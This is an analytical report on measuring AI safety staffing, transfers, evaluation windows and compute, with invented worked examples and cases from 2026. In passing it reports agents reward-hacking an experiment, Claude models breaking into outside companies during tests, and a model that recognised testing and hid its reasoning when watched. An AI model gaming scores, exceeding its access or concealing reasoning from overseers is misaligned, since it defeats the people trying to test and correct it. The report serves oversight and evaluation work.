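Safety research may need especially careful checking because of reward hacking. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. Other agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts, but none had predicted the tricks.

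Checking can be quick. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with the solutions themselves. But they expect some future ideas to be much harder to verify, and they think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing good tests. AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, leaving the rest for people to find.

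For a team with many agents, the number of people who can judge results may matter more than the number who can run experiments. If checking one result takes two hours, a researcher who does nothing else can check 20 in a 40-hour week, however many the agents produce.

### The invented developer's FTEs

The hypothetical developer surveys its 180 research and evaluation staff and finds that they spend 75 percent of their time on safety and the rest on product work and general duties. All the figures in the table are invented.

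| Invented developer | Calculation | Result | Share of 3,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced safety staff | broad headcount | 300 people | 10 percent |
| Research and evaluation staff | 300 × 0.60 | 180 people | 6 percent |
| Time spent on safety | 180 × 0.75 | 135 FTEs | 4.5 percent |

The team's AI agents run on its 2,160 accelerators, so they don't add to the staff count of 135 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Over four weeks of five working days each, these staff provide 2,700 person-days, which have to cover both their own research and any checking of the agents' work.

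## Allowing for staff transfers and departures

The estimate of 135 FTEs for the invented developer is based on the same people staying in the same jobs. But companies move staff into safety work, sometimes at short notice, and safety staff resign. When a company announces that it has moved 100 engineers to safety, the safety team usually gains much less than 100 FTEs in the first few months, because the newcomers have to learn the work and experienced colleagues have to teach them.

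### What a transfer adds and costs

A product engineer can probably learn to lock down network connections within weeks, because the work is software engineering. Designing an experiment to find out whether a model deceives its testers is much less like building products, and may take months of reading and failed attempts to learn. People who train models are better prepared for such experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour to faulty reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules used to train a model. The staff who built those environments may already know a lot about how models cheat in them.

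In the spring of 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Even a well-qualified new researcher may therefore spend the first weeks requesting and waiting for access.

Existing staff also lose time explaining the tools and checking newcomers' work. Judgement is probably the hardest thing to teach. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments that had problems, and human reviewers decided what to do about each flag. Some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say how experienced these reviewers were, but a newcomer could easily make this mistake.

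The work that people leave behind matters to a safety estimate only if it also contributed to safety. Delaying a product feature doesn't reduce safety work. But engineers who reduce the compute needed to run models free up chips for everyone, so moving them could leave the safety team with less compute. Anthropic let its spring security effort take priority over other work, including research, where necessary. If any of the displaced work was alignment research, the estimator should subtract it from the gain.

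If newcomers become productive at an even rate and stay at least until they have finished learning, the gain is:

net person-weeks = people moved × (weeks in the new job − half the ramp-up weeks) − person-weeks that trainers lose

The formula subtracts half the ramp-up period because average productivity over that period is 50 percent. If the newcomers never become as good at the work as the existing staff, the estimator should also multiply the first part by a derating factor for skills. The length of the stay matters so much because the engineers need the same initial training whether they stay for three months or three years.

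### Ramp-up time and Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In one of his examples, three programmers have four months for a job and fall behind, so their manager adds two more. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses three unplanned person-months, two from the newcomers and one from the trainer.

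Brooks also blamed communication. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Growing from 10 people to 15 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 105.

Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying, and later work only partly supports the law. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated software projects in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991) and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always delay it further. Newcomers who arrive early enough have time to make up for the work lost to training them.

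Studies of open-source software have produced conflicting results on how team size affects output per developer. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer examined 58 projects in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016) and found that it fell as teams grew, whereas Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that it rose. The two studies measured output differently, and volunteers who choose to join a project may not behave like employees reassigned by a manager. Neither study directly tested adding people to late work.

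The evidence on how long new staff take to become productive is more consistent. *Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) found that programmers in small and medium projects reached a steady number of tasks per month within a few months, while those in a large project needed up to a year. When adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years.

For research, the closest evidence is *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), in which Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents. They found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This suggests that a good researcher from another field is not immediately a good safety researcher, but it doesn't give a ramp-up time in weeks.

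None of these studies covers safety teams in AI companies, and the software studies predate AI coding agents. Newcomers can now ask an agent many of the questions that colleagues used to answer, so they may become productive sooner than they did in those studies. Agents are probably less help in deciding which experiments are worth running.

Brooks's law should also apply less to some kinds of safety work than to others. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. Many engineers can work on separate flaws like these at once with little coordination. An alignment project built around a single difficult idea is much harder to divide, and ten extra people could easily slow it down.

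### The staff transfers of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, so it was not a response to the incidents before the disclosure in which Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic set strict conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

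Fortune (2026) correctly reported that the moves started in April, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the company as "seconding" the engineers, as if the moves were just starting. Anyone relying on the ITPro article in September might have added 150 people to Anthropic's safety staff when most of them had probably gone back to building products.

If all 150 staff stayed for 12 weeks, they provided 1,800 person-weeks, or about 35 FTEs over a year, before any deduction for ramp-up. None of the three stated destinations is safety research, so the move adds nothing to the narrow count of research and evaluation. Only part of it belongs in the broad count, because keeping a service running isn't safety work.

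Anthropic also moved an undisclosed number of researchers from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Their new work may have been valuable, but it was defence rather than research.

Counting transfers can also miss people who change their work without changing jobs. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for roughly a month and asked the people responsible for them to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some of this was safety work done by people who had not joined a safety team.

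In September, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, which again isn't research. Estimating how many people moved requires the total number of production engineers. Production engineers, who keep large systems running, should need less training for security than most product engineers would, but someone still has to do their old work.

The transfer most relevant to research was at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out steps that the company, which Amodei runs, was taking voluntarily. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November it announced that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, would follow.

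Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes the 100 as additional, so the two groups should be separate. It is less clear whether the first group overlaps with the spring transfers. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* presents the first group's move as a response to incidents that developers had reported since July. If that is right, the group moved after most of the spring teams had finished, but some of its members could also have moved in the spring.

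| Transfer | Timing | Origin | Destination | Amount known to have gone to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 150 people | Early April to early summer for most teams | Product engineering | Security, reliability and privacy | None |
| Anthropic, unknown number | Spring | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Safeguards and security | None |
| OpenAI, a quarter of production engineers | September | Production engineering | Security | None |
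| Anthropic, dozens | Before 30 November | Mainly reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Some, but no split by field |
| Anthropic, more than 100 | Announced 30 November | Technical staff, including senior leaders | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Some, but no split by field |

Only alignment clearly belongs in the narrow count, although some of the people working on monitoring may be developing new methods. If Anthropic divided 100 people evenly among the four fields, 25 would go to alignment, but the real number could be 10 or 70. Mathur's account, the fullest in the press, also leaves out how long the staff will stay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model until January, so it may want its pretraining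 staff back by then.

The November move involves about 2 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but that is a large group compared with the company's safety teams. Even if Anthropic had twice the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March, there would be nearly one newcomer for every two existing safety staff. The senior people who could contribute most to alignment research might spend much of the winter teaching the newcomers.

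### Dissolved teams and departures

An estimate that includes staff who transfer into safety work must also subtract those who leave it. In less than two years, OpenAI dissolved three teams that did safety-related work, and their members went to quite different places.

OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its secured compute. The team ended in May 2024, just after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic to continue alignment research. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some of the remaining members moved to other OpenAI teams where they could work on similar projects.

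In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research outside the industry, and most of the other members joined other teams. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the others took other jobs at OpenAI.

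Only the first of these teams clearly did safety research in the narrow sense. The same definition of safety work should apply to losses and gains, so someone who excludes policy work from a company's safety total shouldn't count the end of AGI Readiness as a large loss of research capacity.

Dissolving a team doesn't remove any FTEs if its members carry on with the same work. They may still get less done, since they no longer have a leader who can argue for their budget, and their new managers may give them other tasks. Someone who worked full-time on alignment and now spends half their time on product work counts as 0.5 FTE, even though they haven't left the company.

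Resignations are a more definite loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained by August. Those who left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, a co-founder who went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo thought they had given up one by one as the company focused more on products.

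This count comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, and tracks a particular group of people, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI hired others to replace them. It also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of current models. OpenAI defended its safety record in a statement to Goldman but gave no figure. Kokotajlo was well placed to know his colleagues, so his number is probably about right for the group he had in mind.

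Replacing such people takes time. If OpenAI had replaced all 14 on the day they left with newcomers who needed six months to reach full productivity, it would still have lost about 3.5 person-years of work. The loss would have been greater if finding the replacements had taken months.

The same calculation gives a derating factor for ordinary turnover. In a hypothetical team of 100 researchers, 20 leave each year. Filling each vacancy takes three months, and each replacement's productivity then rises steadily from zero to full over six months. For each departure, the team loses three months of work during the vacancy and the equivalent of three more during ramp-up, or half a person-year. Twenty departures take away ten of the team's 100 person-years, so the derating factor is 0.9. An FTE figure from a survey that covered the whole year already excludes the vacancies, so the estimator should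 subtract only the ramp-up loss.

Departures continued in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left the company in September. The article calls Coxon both a researcher and an engineer, and neither job title shows how much of his time went to safety. A resignation over safety reduces the safety staff only if the person did safety work, though it may reveal a good deal about the company.

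OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in August that the company's leadership departures weren't "atypical" and only attracted more attention than those elsewhere. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window* reports no turnover figures from him. It would be useful to compare the yearly share of safety staff who leave with the share for the rest of the company. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of one group left in less than a year. That would be high in almost any business, but those departures came two years earlier and involved researchers more than executives.

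A departure from one company may be a gain for another. When Leike moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a senior alignment researcher, but he stayed in the field. Amodei encourages this competition for staff by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. An estimate for a single developer should count each departure as a full loss. An estimate for all developers together should count only the people who leave safety work, plus the time that those who change companies need to settle into their new jobs.

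### Questions to ask about an announced transfer

An estimator should ask the company:

- When did the move start, and has it already ended? The date of the announcement may be months later.
- How many people moved, and how many of them work on the new task full time?
- How many went to research, to evaluation, and to security or monitoring?
- What did they do before? A reinforcement-learning researcher and a web developer will need very different amounts of training for alignment work.
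- Did any of them already do safety work? If so, the company may be counting them twice.
- Who is training them, and which safety projects have slowed down as a result?
- What has to happen before they go back, and who decides?
- How many safety staff left in the same period, and has the company replaced them?

In the spring, Anthropic tied each team's return from assignment to completed work. This is better than a fixed date because a product deadline can't end the assignment early, but it leaves open what happens to the new systems once the people who built them have gone.

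Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could check the answers against team lists. Comparing a list from before the transfer with one from six months later would show who stayed. The lists wouldn't show how much the newcomers had learned, so an evaluator should also ask the people who trained them.

### The invented developer's transfer

The invented developer moves 40 product engineers to safety research and evaluation for 12 weeks, and announces that 340 people now work on safety. The transferred engineers' productivity rises evenly from zero to full over the first eight weeks. During those weeks, 20 existing staff each spend a quarter of their working time training them. All the figures in the tables are invented.

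| Invented transfer | Calculation | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal contribution | 40 × 12 | 480 |
| Work done in weeks 1 to 8 | 40 × 8 × 0.5 | 160 |
| Work done in weeks 9 to 12 | 40 × 4 | 160 |
| Work done by the newcomers | 160 + 160 | 320 |
| Time lost by existing staff | 20 × 8 × 0.25 | 40 |
| Net gain | 320 − 40 | 280 |

Over 12 weeks, 280 person-weeks equal about 23 FTEs. Adding these to the existing 135 gives the developer about 158 FTEs for the quarter, compared with the 340 people in its announcement, and most of that difference existed before the transfer.

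Eight weeks is a short ramp-up for research, so 23 is more likely to be too high than too low. The length of the stay changes the result even more:

| Length of stay | Net person-weeks | FTEs during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 20 | 5 |
| 8 weeks | 120 | 15 |
| 12 weeks | 280 | 23 |
| 52 weeks | 1,880 | 36 |

If the engineers go back after 12 weeks, their 280 person-weeks equal only about 5 FTEs over the whole year. Timing matters just as much before a release. If the developer transfers the 40 engineers on the day its four weeks of testing begin, the training they need cancels out their first two weeks of work, and by the end they have added the equivalent of five full-time testers.

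## Measuring the time available for evaluation

The invented developer also promises four weeks of testing. A company can mean several different things by "testing time":

- The evaluation window is the calendar time from first access to the decision.
- Working days are the days in that window when the evaluators are at work. Four weeks have 28 calendar days but only 20 working days.
- Running time is how long the model takes to complete the tests, including nights and weekends.
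- Time to act is what remains between the evaluators' report and the decision. The company needs it to retrain the model, add safeguards or postpone the release.

An estimator can't add up calendar time, the time tests spend running and the time evaluators spend working, because they overlap. Tests can run all weekend while the evaluators are at home. Staff time also grows with the size of the team. Ten evaluators who work for two weeks put in 100 person-days, so a company could truthfully claim 100 days of testing when the window lasted only two weeks.

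### How long the tests take to run

Evaluators usually give a model the same tasks many times, because it may behave differently on each attempt. Each attempt is a run. The number of runs that can go on at once, the parallel slots, depends on how many accelerators the evaluators have and how many requests the developer lets them send. If all runs take equally long, then:

running time = (runs ÷ parallel slots, rounded up) × length of a run

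The part in brackets is the number of batches. The table shows how long 1,000 runs of 16 hours would take.

| Parallel slots | Batches | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 160 hours |
| 250 | 4 | 64 hours |
| 300 | 4 | 64 hours |
| 500 | 2 | 32 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 | 16 hours |
| 5,000 | 1 | 16 hours |

Going from 250 slots to 300 saves no time, because 1,000 runs still need four batches. Adding slots beyond 1,000 saves no more time, because every run already has its own slot. A 16-hour run can't be split into two eight-hour runs in parallel, because each command depends on the result of the previous one.

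Real runs vary in length, and a good scheduler fills each slot as soon as it becomes free. The test still can't finish before its longest run does. If one run takes 40 hours, the test takes at least 40 hours, even if the other 999 runs finish overnight.

Evaluators also rarely get everything right the first time. They might do a trial round, discover that the model can't use one of its tools, fix the problem and start again. After the main round, they may need a follow-up round to investigate a strange result. If each round consists of 16-hour runs, the three rounds take at least 48 hours, because each depends on the one before.

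### What to deduct from the window

The deductions from the window follow the order of the work:

1. **Access and set-up.** Evaluators need accounts, secure computers and software that works with the new model.
2. **Outages and rate limits.** A rate limit caps the number of requests an evaluator can send in a given time. If it reduces 250 slots to 100, the test in the table takes 160 hours instead of 64. During an outage, evaluators can still read earlier results, so the estimator should deduct only the time they couldn't use.
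3. **Changes of model version.** Developers often keep training a model while others test it. When a new version arrives, evaluators have to repeat some of their work.
4. **Reading transcripts.** A transcript is the record of what the model wrote and did during a run. Someone has to check whether a high score came from skill or cheating, and whether a failure was the model's fault or the test's.
5. **Analysis.** Evaluators compare the results with those of earlier models and decide how much confidence they justify.
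6. **Company review.** The developer checks the report for errors and confidential information. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it.

Reading and most of the analysis are part of testing, so they stay in the total of effective evaluation days, although they compete with everything else for those days. The other losses come off:

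effective evaluation days = working days in the window − set-up − outages − tests repeated after version changes − final report and company review

The deduction for version changes requires some judgement. If the developer has only retrained the model to refuse more requests, earlier results on its knowledge of biology probably still hold, while results on its behaviour don't. An estimator should deduct only the days spent on tests that evaluators had to repeat.

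Extra staff can shorten some of these steps but can't change their order. Ten people can read ten transcripts at the same time, but nobody can finish reading a run's transcript before the run ends, test the final version before the developer has trained it, or review a report before it is written.

### Reading 141,006 evaluation runs

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the review began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, so the first review took at most nine days and covered an average of more than 15,000 runs a day.

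People could not have read all the runs in the time available. At ten minutes per run, one full-time reader would need about 12 years, and 100 readers would need 29 working days. Software must therefore have done most of the first pass, with people reading the runs it selected.

SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in six test runs, or about one in 23,500. Reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

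Once the software has picked out a suspicious run, judging it takes time. In the tests, Claude was told to find secret data on another machine and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Help Net Security reports that in two of those four, the model wrongly concluded that the real company was an intended part of the exercise. A reader has to follow the model's reasoning step by step to tell this kind of confusion from deliberate disregard.

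The first review also missed an incident from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems during another test. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, by which time it was searching far more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Even at one minute each, reading them all would take about 4,000 working years.

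A record of the January break-in existed when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. A longer evaluation window would have helped only if Anthropic had used the extra time to search the transcripts. The number of completed runs is therefore a poor measure of testing. An estimator should also count how many of those runs software had checked and how many a person had read by the decision date.

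### Reported testing periods

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

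Both accounts could be true. Automation can greatly shorten a test that evaluators already know how to run, but it helps less with finding a danger nobody has thought to test for. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests such discoveries can take months. The newspaper's sources spoke anonymously, so outsiders couldn't check how many days each group had.

In a report published the same month, METR said it got access to OpenAI's o3 model about three weeks before the release. It cautioned that more effort might have brought out better performance, because it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and had tried the models only with simple scaffolds. The British body now called the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart gave a similar warning in November 2024, noting that they had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with limited time and resources.

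Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received its first version of the model in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. The model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment.

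OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posed the same difficulty later in the year. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another month of the same tests would probably have left them just as unsure. They needed time to invent better tests, which is harder to schedule than time to run existing ones.

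Some recent studies have been much longer. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to training data, compute figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Those dates span 57 weekdays, but METR couldn't have spent all of them on Anthropic's newest model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models during this period or shortly before it, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October, so the last existed in finished form for only part of the study.

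Even after 11 weeks, METR had no confidence in its conclusion about what might slow future progress, and its understanding of that question had changed several times during the work. Readers of the report can't see most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

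Apollo has arranged a longer stay at OpenAI, where six of its people will work inside the company for four months under agreements from November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is about two person-years. Apollo will also publish a list of the questions it couldn't assess. Other developers and evaluators could easily copy this practice, since a list of untested risks is better evidence of whether the evaluation period was long enough than the number of days is.

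| Evaluator and subject | Access | Approximate working days | Decision that set the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI's o3 | About three weeks | 15 | Release in April 2025 |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than two weeks | Fewer than 10 | Release in February 2026 |
| METR, speed of research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | 57 | None |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI's models and safeguards | Four months | 85 | None |

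The table gives working days before any deductions. The two long studies had no release date to meet, so neither had an evaluation window in the strict sense. They show that developers can host outsiders for months, but not that a developer would hold back a finished model that long for outside testing.

Evaluators also need to report early enough for the company to respond. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). A company can stop a release as soon as it decides to, but correcting the behaviour behind the concerns can take weeks, and the corrected model then needs its own tests.

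### Testing before internal use

A model can do harm before its release because staff may let it write code, run experiments or control other agents soon after training, and sometimes before training ends. Anthropic's employees were already using unreleased models in October 2026, when they told METR how much the latest one sped up their work. An evaluator who started testing that model in October was too late to inform the decision to use it inside the company, though they might still have been in time to inform the decision to release it.

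Release and internal use also require different tests. Before a release, a company needs to know whether outside users could misuse the model and whether its filters would stop them. Before internal use, the more urgent dangers are that the model sabotages research, copies its own weights or breaks into other systems. The company's own agents may have access to source code and internal tools that no customer would get, so a filter that blocks customers' requests for help with weapons offers little protection against these dangers.

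Outsiders can see the date of a public release, but internal use may begin with one researcher and spread over several weeks. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic limited internal use of one model while testing continued. This reduces the danger, but for the staff who kept their access, the time to evaluate the model before internal use had already ended.

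Testing involves some of the same dangers, since evaluators have to run the model to test it. The model that broke into outside systems in January was an early version being evaluated. Companies therefore need to check their containment before the first test, which adds to the set-up time.

The rules on internal use are also looser. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If a company never has to formally decide on internal use, an estimator has no end date for the evaluation window.

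Releases can also come in stages. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos model only to cybersecurity firms so that they could fix flaws in important software. The firms began getting access in April 2026, and general customers had to wait until June. An evaluator with access from early February would have had about two months before the first firms received the model and about four before the wider release. Either number could appear in an announcement, so an estimator should give a separate window for each group that gets access.

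### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait at least six more weeks before pretraining its next model. The work had been due to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety work hadn't progressed enough by then. According to WSOC-TV, he said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

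The six-week delay creates no evaluation time for the next model, because that model doesn't exist yet. Evaluators can use the delay to test existing models or prepare better tests. They have at most 30 working days, minus the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. Much of that time will go to the staff transfers and more secure computing systems that Scripps News describes.

If the next model's release also moves back six weeks, its evaluation window stays as long as Anthropic had planned. If the company keeps the original date, it will have to save six weeks somewhere, and testing comes last, when a late project has the least time to spare.

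An estimator should also avoid counting the delay twice. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed in October that the company would postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that this is the same delay, and the timing makes that very likely. The article also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. The legal risk of a false statement to investors is good reason to believe the company moved something, but only its internal schedules could show by how much.

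Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models it had already trained. This does create evaluation time, because evaluators can test those models now. The company hasn't set an end date, so nobody can yet say how many days the postponement adds.

The planned 14-day wait before each new frontier model can help build stronger ones also creates evaluation time. Fourteen days contain ten working days. If evaluators need three to set up and three to write a report, four are left for testing. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which would make a much larger difference than the number of calendar days suggests:

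| Length of wait | Working days | Left after six days of set-up and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 4 |
| 60 days | 43 | 37 |
| 90 days | 64 | 58 |

Set-up and reporting take six days whether the wait is 14 days or 60, which leaves 8 days for testing in the first case and 54 in the second. The longer wait is about four times as long but allows nearly seven times as many days of testing.

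Chips are unlikely to limit the evaluation. 250 parallel slots running continuously for 14 days could complete 21 batches of 16-hour runs, or 5,250 runs. Reading every transcript, at half an hour each, would take 2,625 hours, enough to occupy 33 people for the full ten working days. Evaluators would have to rely on software to select most of what they read.

The 14-day period may also be shorter in practice. If Anthropic takes four days to clear a model for internal use, safety researchers have ten calendar days left. Other staff can presumably use the model for ordinary work during the wait, so the tests don't have to finish before internal use begins.

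Most importantly, the wait ends on a set date, whatever the evaluators have found by then. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic hasn't promised to let anyone verify the 14-day wait or to publish a log of which jobs used the model. Anthropic also decides for itself which research is exempt as safety work. These are fair criticisms of the wait as a safeguard, but it still provides useful evaluation time, since without it a new model might start helping with its successor on the day its training ends. The wait would be much more useful if the model also had to pass a test before the wait could end.

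### The invented developer's effective evaluation days

In this invented example, the developer gives its evaluators access four weeks before it decides whether to release the model. The evaluators spend three days on set-up and begin testing. The developer then sends a newer version of the model, and the evaluators have to repeat four days of tests. The report and the developer's review take the last three days.

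| Invented developer | Working days |
|---|---|
| Evaluation window of four weeks | 20 |
| Access and set-up | −3 |
| Tests repeated after the version change | −4 |
| Report and company review | −3 |
| Effective evaluation days | 10 |

The 1,000 runs of 16 hours from the earlier example would fit easily, since 250 slots could finish them in less than three days. Reading the transcripts at half an hour each would take 500 hours, enough to occupy seven people for nearly all of the ten days.

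This schedule also leaves the company no time to act on the report, which is ready only on the day of the decision. If the company wanted a week to fix problems, the evaluators would have five effective days instead of ten, and nobody would have tested the corrected model.

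## Combining compute, staff and time in one estimate

The invented developer's effective resources are 2,160 accelerators, 158 FTEs in the quarter of the staff transfer, and ten days to test a new model. Plenty of one resource doesn't always make up for a lack of another, so adding the three into one score would make companies easy to rank but could make the ranking badly wrong.

For example, suppose two teams do research that needs 20 accelerators per FTE. Team A has 5,000 accelerators and 50 FTEs, and team B has 2,000 accelerators and 100 FTEs. If we count one point for every 20 accelerators and one point for every FTE, A scores 300 and B scores 200. But A has only enough people to use 1,000 of its accelerators, while B has enough to use all 2,000, so B can do twice as much research.

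### The binding-constraint rule

The simplest rule that avoids this mistake is to work out how much research each resource could support alone and take the smallest answer:

research supported, in FTEs = the smaller of (accelerators ÷ accelerators needed per FTE) and (FTEs available)

The compute and staff estimates have to cover the same period. A team that averages 158 FTEs over a quarter may have far fewer in the month when it gets its chips.

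Time should be treated separately because projects can't divide it among themselves. Two projects that run side by side both use the same ten days, so the estimator should check whether each project fits into the time available.

In the invented case, suppose the developer's safety researchers each need 20 accelerators and share the same 2,160 throughout the quarter. All the figures in the table are invented.

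| Invented developer | Needed | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators for 158 FTEs | 158 × 20 = 3,160 | 2,160 | Compute binds, and supports 2,160 ÷ 20 = 108 FTEs |
| Staff to use 2,160 accelerators | 108 FTEs | 158 FTEs | 50 FTEs more than the chips can support |
| Days for the release tests | 14 | 10 | Time binds |

Compute was already the binding constraint before the transfer, since the original 135 FTEs needed 2,700 accelerators. Under this rule, the 23 FTEs the developer gained by moving 40 engineers added no experiments.

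The release tests need 14 days, but only 10 are available. Whether more staff would help depends on how the 14 days are spent. If eight days go to rounds of runs that must be done in sequence and six to reading transcripts, tripling the number of readers could cut the reading to two days, and the tests would just fit. If the rounds alone took 11 days, no number of readers would be enough. The developer would have to postpone its decision or drop some tests, and if it drops tests, it should say which ones.

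### When one resource can replace another

The rule is too strict for a department that can choose among projects. A researcher who can't get 20 accelerators may be able to study a smaller model with five. If 91 of the invented developer's 158 FTEs do research that needs 20 accelerators each and the other 67 do research that needs five each, all of them can work with a total of about 2,160 accelerators. The rule still holds for each project, but the company can't claim that all 158 FTEs are studying its newest models.

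Substitution also happens within a project. Researchers with few chips can plan more carefully, test ideas on small models first and run only the most promising experiments at full size. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Higher values mean easier replacement, while at zero neither input can replace the other and the minimum rule holds exactly.

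Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A strong response suggests that companies can readily use chips in place of people. They estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which would make the minimum rule much too strict.

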